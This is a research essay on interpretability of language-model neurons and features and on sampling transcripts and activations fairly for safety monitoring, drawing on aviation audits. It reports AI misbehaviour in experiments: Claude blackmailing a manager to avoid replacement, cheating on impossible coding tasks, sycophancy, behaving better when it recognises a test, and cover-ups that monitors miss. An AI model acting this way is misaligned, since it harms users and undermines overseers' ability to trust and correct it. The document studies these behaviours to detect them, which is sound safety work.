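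## What has looking inside normally working models changed?

Several studies from late 2026 suggest that much of the field gave up too soon on the idea that a single neuron does something a person can describe, partly because researchers had learned from an unusual network. Neurons in working networks had seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of things, so the idea had been out of favor for years when Shone and Dunlap assumed it in comparing neurons before and after finetuning.

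### Cats and cars in one neuron

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it appears to have several unrelated functions. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer language model in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron did. In a project Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

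The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Suppose each concept i has a direction dᵢ of length 1, and the activation is x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where fᵢ is how strongly concept i is present. Measuring x along the first direction gives

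d₁·x = f₁ + f₂(d₁·d₂) + f₃(d₁·d₃) + …

The first term is the correct value and the rest is interference. For example, three concepts can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which makes the dot product of any two directions −0.5. If only concept 2 is present, at strength 1, concept 1 measures −0.5 instead of 0, and the network can remove this error by treating negative values as zero. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, concept 1 measures 0.5 instead of 1, which is harder to fix. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

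If this is how networks work, there is little point in studying neurons one at a time. Cats and cars might share a neuron only because they rarely interfere with each other, so the pairing would reveal almost nothing about how the network processes either. Researchers would first have to untangle the network, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and then study the autoencoder's features.

### An unusual specimen

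Cammarata helped to establish this view, then argued in October 2026 that the main evidence for it was misleading. Early interpretability researchers concentrated on InceptionV1, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the network's architecture, which overloaded its later layers, and weak tools that made those layers look even less coherent. Cammarata retrained the network with changes from later architectures that were meant to help deep layers learn. With the network's size and training data kept the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

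Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. This is not what we would expect if networks combine unrelated concepts in single neurons when they run out of neurons, because the smallest versions should then have done so the most.

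The original example of superposition was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. In it, a car feature seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

This bias in the choice of specimen is related to a bias towards failures but has a different remedy. InceptionV1 was a working network, and nobody chose it because it had gone wrong. Showing it a fairer sample of ordinary pictures would only have confirmed that its late layers were hard to read, so researchers had to examine a network with a different design. Similarly, the errors in Penfield's motor map had more to do with his methods than with his patients' illnesses.

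*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers, which contain well-known neurons that respond to curves. The autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. An architecture that overloads the later layers doesn't obviously explain these early-layer results. They are good evidence that a list of neurons can leave out things the network represents, but weaker evidence that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily, because an autoencoder can also divide one broad but coherent neuron into narrower features.

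### Neurons in working language models

Cammarata gives preliminary figures for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many neurons look stranger than they are because they acquired their jobs in stages. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily mistake its jobs for an arbitrary mixture.

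Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the claim more formally in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model. In such a model, many of the neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drove each neuron and which later parts of the model used its output. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the others.

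AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the team tested whether the descriptions were useful. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

Random text is an easy comparison. For a neuron described as responding to Colorado, passages about Utah would be a harder test, for the same reason that harmless look-alikes were harder for the prompt-injection probes. The descriptions also work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that the model depends most on these activations, and they accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

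*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, shifts the question from what makes a neuron fire to what it contributes. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so it can push in only two directions, one for each sign. Shone and Dunlap worked out which words each push makes more likely. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the Gospel writer John, and in each case it makes the word "John" more likely. Judged only by what makes it fire, the neuron looks polysemantic, and an automated description based on its activations omits the name.

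Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This does not contradict the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron fires on both a hacking tool and an evangelist, and someone who counts those as two concepts could still call it polysemantic. The new result matters more for predicting what the neuron will do to the output.

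They also addressed two other reasons for abandoning neurons. The first was that the same pattern might mean different things in different layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. The second was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Researchers do usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

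### Clean neurons, but how many?

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a model would be hard to understand if it used too many of them at once. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the Goodfire sparsity test on 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, too many for anyone to read a description of each. The number also rose in the three other families of standard (not mixture-of-experts) models, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

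Under Goodfire's rule, the model keeps 7.8% of its active neurons, but Goodfire's test left alone a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18%, according to inneratom-ai.

inneratom-ai also found a selection effect. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective when tested on the tokens that the router sent to them. Sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent order came from the sorting. This may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

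The two sides may partly be talking about different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the list of numbers that every layer shares, but not in the neurons inside each layer, because the shared list needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also points out that one method for breaking down a model's weights found fewer active components than neurons, which suggests no shortage of neurons.

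Anthropic's interpretability researchers still held the older view in August 2026, when *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) assumed that each neuron contributes to several features. The paper also describes a problem that clean neurons or features would not solve. Because everything passes through a shared list, the weights can strongly connect two features that are never active together. Anthropic had found that many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. A researcher who read only the weights might describe mechanisms that never operate, so even someone who has every weight needs to run the model on ordinary text.

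### Emotion concepts

Two other Anthropic studies looked for general mechanisms, and they show more clearly what a collection of failures would have missed. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns that represent emotions. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main variation that also appeared in neutral text. They stress that finding such patterns does not imply that the model feels anything.

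The team then ran the model on large collections of documents and public chatbot conversations, and the passages that activated each pattern most strongly expressed the matching emotion. The patterns respond to meaning as well as emotional words. In one test, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. The "terrified" pattern was more active in later layers when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000.

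Natural text also cast doubt on another probe, which the researchers had trained on specially written dialogues to detect an emotion that a character has but may not be expressing. On dialogues kept out of training, the probe chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But the natural passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the synthetic dialogues and did not treat it as evidence of a lasting emotional state.

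Some of the patterns affect misbehaviour. In a test where the model can blackmail a manager to avoid being replaced, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 did so 22% of the time. Turning up the "desperate" pattern raised this to 72%, and turning it down, or turning up "calm", reduced it to zero. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. In one example, the model cheated after being steered towards "desperate" while showing no desperation in its text.

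Researchers who studied only blackmail transcripts could have found the same pattern and shown that it matters. But they might have called it a blackmail feature, because they would not have seen it respond to a user who has just received an eviction notice. The risk of mislabeling a pattern is clearer with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The "loving" pattern is strongly active in the most sycophantic parts of Claude's replies, but it was also active in all twelve of the emotional scenarios used to check the patterns, including messages from a user whose home was being broken into and from one whose dog had just died, so its activity alone is not a reliable sign of sycophancy. Turning it down made the model less sycophantic but harsher. Researchers who measured only sycophancy would have missed the harshness.

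An emotion pattern may not mean the same thing at every strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt built the vector to do this, so the result doesn't show that emotion patterns behave the same way. But in Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments, turning "angry" up a little increased blackmail, while turning it up further reduced it. At the higher strength, the model exposed the manager's affair to the whole company, so it had nothing left to blackmail him with.

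### A workspace for unspoken words

The other study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), borrows its main idea from global workspace theory in brain research. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing happens in specialised systems without our awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many systems can use. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with a similar function in Claude. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

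Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates which words an activation disposes the model to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation h would change the final layer's activation, and averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the weights that convert the final layer into word scores, gives a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out what the activation would generally lead the model to mention, not just its effect in one sentence. Shone and Dunlap used this lens to interpret the neurons they studied.

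The words it finds can be intermediate steps that the model never writes. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model represents "spider" before answering "8". The researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer became "6". In Sonnet 4.5, such swaps worked in 70% of trials on 50 similar prompts.

Much of what the model does doesn't depend on these patterns. While the model processed a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right width although no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did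 appear when the researchers asked how long a line was.

To see how general this division is, the team removed the ten most active word patterns at each token across a range of layers. On text resembling pretraining documents, most predictions did not change. Across fourteen tasks, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but it did much worse at multi-step reasoning, translation and writing sonnets. As with memory patients, the impaired tasks may just be harder. The Spanish experiment is more convincing because the swap changed some answers in a predictable way but did not affect a task that used the same information.

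Studying failures could have revealed some of the workspace's contents. For example, the lens picked up "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. But the researchers found the division between the workspace and everything else by examining tasks the model does well, and that division changes how investigators should read a failure. The word patterns account for less than 10% of the variation in activations, so if "deceive" never appears in the lens during an incident, the model may still be using that concept, just as it used line lengths when no numbers appeared.

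The comparison with the brain also has limits, since Claude has no obvious equivalent of the brain's separate specialised systems or of the loops that carry signals back and forth between its regions. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, commented on the study while it was still in progress. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is closer to a collaboration than to an outside check on a finished result.

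### Ordinary text is not everyday use

These findings didn't require a sample of failures, but they also didn't come from a random sample of what people ask models to do. Gurnee and colleagues wrote most of their prompts for the experiments, including the eight passages in the language test. For broader checks they used documents that are ordinary input for a model that continues text, but most people use Claude as an assistant. The team found that after the training that turns a text-continuing model into an assistant, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appear in the workspace while the model is still reading the user's message. A sample of documents would miss most of these reactions.

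The emotion study came closer, because its natural text included real conversations with chatbots. But the researchers used that text to find the strongest examples of each emotion. In the part of the study they call "in the wild", they also ranked transcripts from over 6,000 evaluation scenarios by how active each emotion's pattern was, and read the top fifty for each. Reading only the top fifty can't show how often a pattern is active in normal use.

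Under the standard testingthewaters proposes for neurons, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. An explanation could meet that standard on encyclopaedia articles and still fail it on a long coding session.

One of the emotion study's examples comes from a coding session inside Anthropic, where the "desperate" pattern became more active as the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. The same pattern can cause cheating on impossible tasks, so a developer might want an alarm that goes off when it becomes active. To estimate how many of the warnings would be false, someone would have to measure the pattern in coding sessions chosen without regard to how desperate the model seemed or how the session ended.

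## How could internals be sampled more fairly, and at what cost?

Airlines once learned about danger mainly from crashes and pilots' incident reports. They now also study flights where nothing went wrong, and some of their methods would suit language models.

### Watching flights that land safely

Crash investigators have long relied on flight recorders. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how airlines in Europe and Asia, and later a few in the United States, began to analyse the same kind of data from uneventful flights. A computer checks each flight against 40 to 80 limits, such as a maximum rate of descent, and staff investigate any flight that exceeds one. One airline used this analysis to confirm that its pilots descended too fast more often at one US runway than at others, because air traffic control had set the approach too high. Sharing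 the finding with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led to a change in the approach.

Flight data don't show what the crew was doing, so airlines also run audits in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on regular flights. The FAA traces these audits to a request from Delta Air Lines, which wanted to know whether a three-day training course had affected how crews flew. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarises 4,532 such observations from 25 audits. About 80% of flights involved at least one crew error, and about a third got into an "undesired" state, such as flying at the wrong speed. The approach to landing was unstable on 5% of flights, and crews usually landed anyway, abandoning only 5% of those approaches (about 11 flights).

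About one ordinary flight in 20 has an unstable approach, which nobody could have learned from crashes alone. An investigator who finds one before a crash may still be right that it contributed. The rate in ordinary flights can also change the explanation for an error. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), a guide for airlines, gives the example of a phrase that crews must call out during descent. If 5% of crews get it wrong, those crews may have a problem, but if 50% do, the procedure is probably at fault.

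Continental Airlines learned from its 1996 audit that it had no clear rules on when to abandon an approach. The airline set up committees to work on the findings and trained its pilots, and a second audit in 2000 found 70% fewer approaches that broke the rules. The figure comes from the airline's own safety director, and there was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from the UN's aviation agency, compares crash investigation to an autopsy, which can reveal what killed a patient but not how common those circumstances are. The manual also defends crash investigation, because someone who had watched only normal flights would have no basis for judging which behaviour is unsafe.

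Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, argue more broadly that safety staff in health care study almost nothing but failures, even if only one event in 10,000 goes wrong. They call this approach Safety-I. They think work usually goes well because people adjust to changing conditions, and that the same adjustments occasionally lead to harm. Explaining the harm therefore requires understanding the successes, an approach they call Safety-II. They want to combine the two.

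Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks they have misdescribed existing practice, which has always been mainly about prevention. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) also objects that "goes right" is too vague to be useful, since a chemical plant can meet its daily quota while polluting its surroundings. She adds that a long run without accidents tends to make people overconfident, even if the risk has stayed the same. She would look for hazards, meaning system states that can lead to a loss, instead of counting successes.

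Leveson's advice helps researchers decide what to look for in ordinary transcripts from language models. An agent that has picked up a password it doesn't need is in a hazardous state whether or not it uses the password. Researchers can also test the Safety-II claim that success and failure come from the same processes in a model. The villain features behind emergent misalignment support this claim, but the apparent blocks that unlearning adds to a model do not.

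### Counting what the monitor missed

The simplest fair design is to sample transcripts of ordinary use at random, each with the same chance of selection. This gives an unbiased estimate of how often a feature is active, including in situations no safety team thought to check. Real use also has an advantage over tests, because a model can recognise a test and behave better, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Similarly, flight crews who distrust an observer give an "angel" performance, according to the FAA's guide.

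Researchers may still want more transcripts of some kinds than a plain random sample would give. They can sample different groups at different rates, as long as they record the rates. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 transcripts, a monitor flags 10,000 of them, and researchers read 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged transcripts, looking for a particular feature.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
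| All transcripts | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Transcripts read | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Feature found in | 500 | 10 |
| Weight of each transcript read | 2 | 198 |
| Estimated total with the feature | 1,000 | 1,980 |

The feature appears in 510 of the 10,000 transcripts they read, or 5.1%. But they read half of the flagged transcripts and only one in 198 of the others, so each transcript is weighted by 1 divided by its probability of selection, which gives 2 if it was flagged and 198 if it wasn't. The feature appears in 500 of the flagged transcripts they read and 10 of the unflagged ones, so the estimated total is 500 × 2 + 10 × 198 = 2,980, or about 0.3% of all transcripts. The monitor did not flag about two-thirds of these, so reading only flagged transcripts would have missed them.

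The weighted estimate is unbiased but not very precise, because most of it comes from ten cases. One more case among the unflagged transcripts would have added 198 to the total. A standard 95% interval for a count of ten runs from about 4.8 to 18.4, which puts the overall rate between about 0.2% and 0.46%. Even if the researchers had found no cases among the 5,000 unflagged transcripts, the full set could still have contained about 600.

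If researchers read equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts, the standard error of their estimate of this rate, a measure of the typical error due to chance, is about 630 transcripts. Reading 10,000 transcripts chosen at random would reduce it to about 550, and reading about 640 flagged and 9,360 unflagged transcripts would reduce it to about 470. The equal split is better for studying what the feature does, because it provides 510 examples, compared with about 30 from a random sample.

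### Controls and near misses

To explain a particular failure, researchers need comparison cases that resemble it. The closest match is usually another run from the same prompt. A language model's output is partly random, so ten runs of one prompt might produce one cover-up and nine honest reports. These runs are identical until their wording diverges, so they match more closely than any two patients could.

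Such close matching can also hide a cause. Suppose the task is impossible and a "desperate" pattern is active in all ten runs. Comparing the one cover-up with the nine honest reports would suggest that the pattern made no difference, even though the cover-up might not have happened without it. Researchers would need a second control, such as a version of the task that the model can complete. They also can't estimate absolute rates from matched controls, because they choose those controls to resemble failures.

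Near misses, in which the model considers a bad action and declines, can help show what stops it. But one good outcome can be luck, as it may have been when Anthropic's research model broke off its attack. Researchers can get more reliable evidence by replaying each near miss many times and recording how often the model declines. They can also create near misses by restarting a known failure just before the harmful step and keeping the runs in which the model doesn't take it.

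Finding near misses in everyday traffic is harder. ICAO warns that crews get so used to their own shortcuts that they no longer think to report them. A search of a model's written reasoning has a similar gap, since the model may not mention an action it treats as routine. Searching activations could find some of these actions, but only those that someone has already thought to look for.

### One model through training

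Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so they can record the same model repeatedly on the same text. But it is hard to know whether a feature at one checkpoint is the same as a feature at the next. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate dictionary for each checkpoint and pairs up the features whose activity rises and falls on the same pieces of text. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that such matching is error-prone, because two dictionaries can learn partly different features just because they started from different random numbers. A feature that seems to vanish during training may still be in the model and only be missing from the second dictionary.

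*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) avoids this by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Each feature has its own pattern at every checkpoint, and the relative size of these patterns indicates when the feature emerged. Developers would still have to choose what text to use. A feature that becomes common on web pages during training may behave differently in coding sessions.

Repeated measurement is also useful for studying behaviour. Anthropic found cases of biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but these cases did not become more common as training went on. The company took this as a sign that its training tasks were not directly rewarding biased reasoning. It could not have inferred this from the transcripts of those cases alone.

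With enough recordings, a developer could publish a reference range showing how often each common feature is active, much as the atlas of normal brain activity does for electrical rhythms. An investigator who found a concealment feature active during a cover-up could then check whether it is active in one in ten ordinary transcripts or one in 10,000. The developer would have to specify the model version, the dictionary, the kind of text and the level of activity that counts as "active".

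*Features have life history* counts a feature as alive only if it is active on at least 0.5% of text samples. A similar cut-off would have excluded the feature in the example above, which appears in about 0.3% of transcripts. Features related to rare failures are likely to be even rarer.

### Failures too rare to sample

Random sampling is a very inefficient way to study rare failures. If one run in 100,000 fails, researchers would need ten million runs to collect about 100 failures, and they would spend nearly all their effort on runs that went well.

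This is a good argument against relying on random samples alone. Researchers can instead keep every failure they find, add matched controls, and use a much smaller random sample to measure how common the relevant features are. They still need to estimate the failure rate, and several methods do this by making failures more common and then correcting for the increase.

Importance sampling does this with a second model that fails more often, such as a version with less safety training. Researchers generate N responses from this variant and calculate

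failure rate ≈ (1/N) × sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the failing responses x

where P(x) is the probability that the original model would produce that response and Q(x) is the variant's probability. If the original would produce a response once in a million runs and the variant once in a hundred, each occurrence counts as only 0.0001 of a failure. The principle is the same as for the weights of 2 and 198.

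The method works badly if the variant rarely fails in the way the original does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. If the original produces a particular harmful response once in 1,000 runs and the variant once in a million, most samples from the variant will miss it. In a sample that includes it, the response will get a weight of 1,000 and make the estimate far too high.

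In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri gradually blend the two models. They used Qwen 3 4B and a version of it from which someone had removed the internal direction associated with refusing. At each step, they mixed the scores the two models gave to each possible next token:

mixed score = α × original score + (1 − α) × variant score

The mixed model is the variant at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. They found that once the mixed model complied with a harmful request less than 50% of the time, the logarithm of its compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. Suppose the rate is 10% at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8. Extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, for the original model, without anyone observing such a rare event.

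Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on requests that Qwen never complied with in 100 attempts. With up to 30 times fewer runs, it matched direct sampling at identifying which of these requests Qwen complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts. This test measures how well the method sorts requests by risk, not how accurately it estimates each rate. They also warn that the straight line may not hold in other settings.

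Failures from a variant are less useful for studying internals, because the variant's activations may differ from the original's. Researchers could feed the variant's failing text back through the original model and read the activations there. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead generate text only from the original, so any failures are its own. They use the model's internals to judge which unfinished responses are more likely to end in failure, and periodically shift sampling effort towards those. Researchers would therefore need the sampling weights to work out which kinds of failure are typical.

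All these methods still require data on what people ask. A prompt that fails once in a million runs but makes up a tenth of all conversations causes 100 failures per billion conversations, while a prompt that fails once in 1,000 runs but makes up one conversation in a million causes only one. Pernice and Aranguri used 200 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, which doesn't show how often a developer's users send such requests. A mixed design would draw prompts at random from real traffic and then use these methods to estimate each prompt's failure rate.

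### Storage, tools and privacy

Recording one layer takes surprisingly little storage and time. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured 4 to 41 mebibytes of activations per run for a model with 7 billion weights. That comes to about 40 to 430 gigabytes for the 10,000 transcripts in the example and 4 to 43 terabytes for all one million. Capturing the activations caused no measurable delay for a single request and slowed the model by 0.067% when it processed eight at once. Recording every layer of a larger model would take far more storage.

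Developers can also save only the text and the exact model version, then recompute activations when needed. The recomputed activations will differ slightly from the originals, because rounding depends on how many requests the computer handles together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes and found that such differences were harmless for a fixed input. The saved text should therefore include the model's reply, because generating it again could produce different text.

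Recording live traffic is also awkward in practice, because the software that runs large models combines many users' requests in each calculation, and the position of each user's numbers changes from step to step. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a system that tracks these positions so that developers can run their own probes on live requests.

A person or a program then has to interpret the recordings. A person spending five minutes on each transcript would need more than 800 hours for 10,000 of them. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes can perform about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text, with about a million times less computation, so a developer could run one on all million transcripts. But if a concept is present in 0.3% of them and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 1.3% in total. Checking a random sample by hand would help correct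 this overestimate.

Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with a language model, sending the language model only the cases where the probe was uncertain. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. They also tested their probes on randomly chosen long prompts from real traffic, which is one of the clearer examples of researchers reading internals on ordinary inputs. However, they used those prompts only to measure false alarms, not to describe what the probed model normally does.

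The text used to train a dictionary is also a sample, so a dictionary trained on web pages may have no entry for a pattern that occurs mainly in conversations. In *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained theirs on a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. The conversations date from 2023, so they include little of the long agent work that models do now. The researchers averaged the activations over each whole message, which gives a reply of 1,000 tokens one set of active features instead of 1,000. An AI judge preferred the averaged features 77% of the time for describing a message completely, but they were worse at identifying a particular message among ten (74% versus 95%). Der, Kamath and Thompson also say that researchers typically begin with transcripts of concerning behaviour and look for the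 features active in them, a habit that a random sample would correct.

Privacy may be a harder problem than cost. In the example, researchers read 5,000 conversations that nobody had any reason to suspect. GAO found that data protection was the main obstacle for US airlines too. Pilots feared punishment, and airlines worried that the press or opponents in lawsuits would get the data. In agreements with pilots' unions, airlines generally promised not to use the recordings for discipline and to remove identifying details, usually within seven days.

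Removing names would protect chatbot users less well, because people often describe their own lives in their conversations. Deleting the text and keeping the activations isn't safe either, since an NLA can turn an activation back into a description. Developers could compute the feature counts automatically and show researchers only the totals, but then nobody could check what a feature was responding to. Asking users for consent would allow closer study, but the sample would be less representative.

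Another compromise is to write a description of the traffic and have a language model generate examples from it. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* simulates this situation for training probes. Using generated examples would protect individual conversations, but they would leave out anything missing from the description.

### What is normal for a model?

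Even with unlimited access, researchers would have to decide what to count. Suppose 99 of every 100 conversations are everyday chats of 1,000 tokens and the other is a coding session of a million tokens. The coding session is 1% of the conversations but 91% of the tokens. Everyday chat would therefore look typical in a random sample of conversations, and coding would look typical in a random sample of tokens. Both samples are valid, but a feature related to computer errors would seem rare in the first and common in the second. Longer transcripts also give a feature more chances to appear, so its rate per transcript depends partly on length.

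The FAA's guide suggests sampling each of an airline's fleets in proportion to its departures, with at least 50 flights from each. A developer could similarly sample chat, coding and agent work separately, with a minimum for each, and publish a range for each and a weighted total. It would have to decide whether to include its own tests and training runs, which can be very numerous and made up most of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched after its incidents.

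Common behaviour can still be bad. Most of the flights that Merritt and Klinect describe contained an error. If a model routinely flatters its users, the features involved will fall within its reference range, and an investigator who looks only for unusual activity will miss them. A doctor can compare a patient with people who are healthy by some other measure, but nobody has a version of Claude that is independently known to be healthy.

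A range also goes out of date as people find new uses for a model and developers update it. Shire and Kim found that such updates can sharply change a probe's false alarm rate even when the probe itself stays the same. A developer would have to measure the ranges again after each update, preferably before it needs them to investigate an incident.
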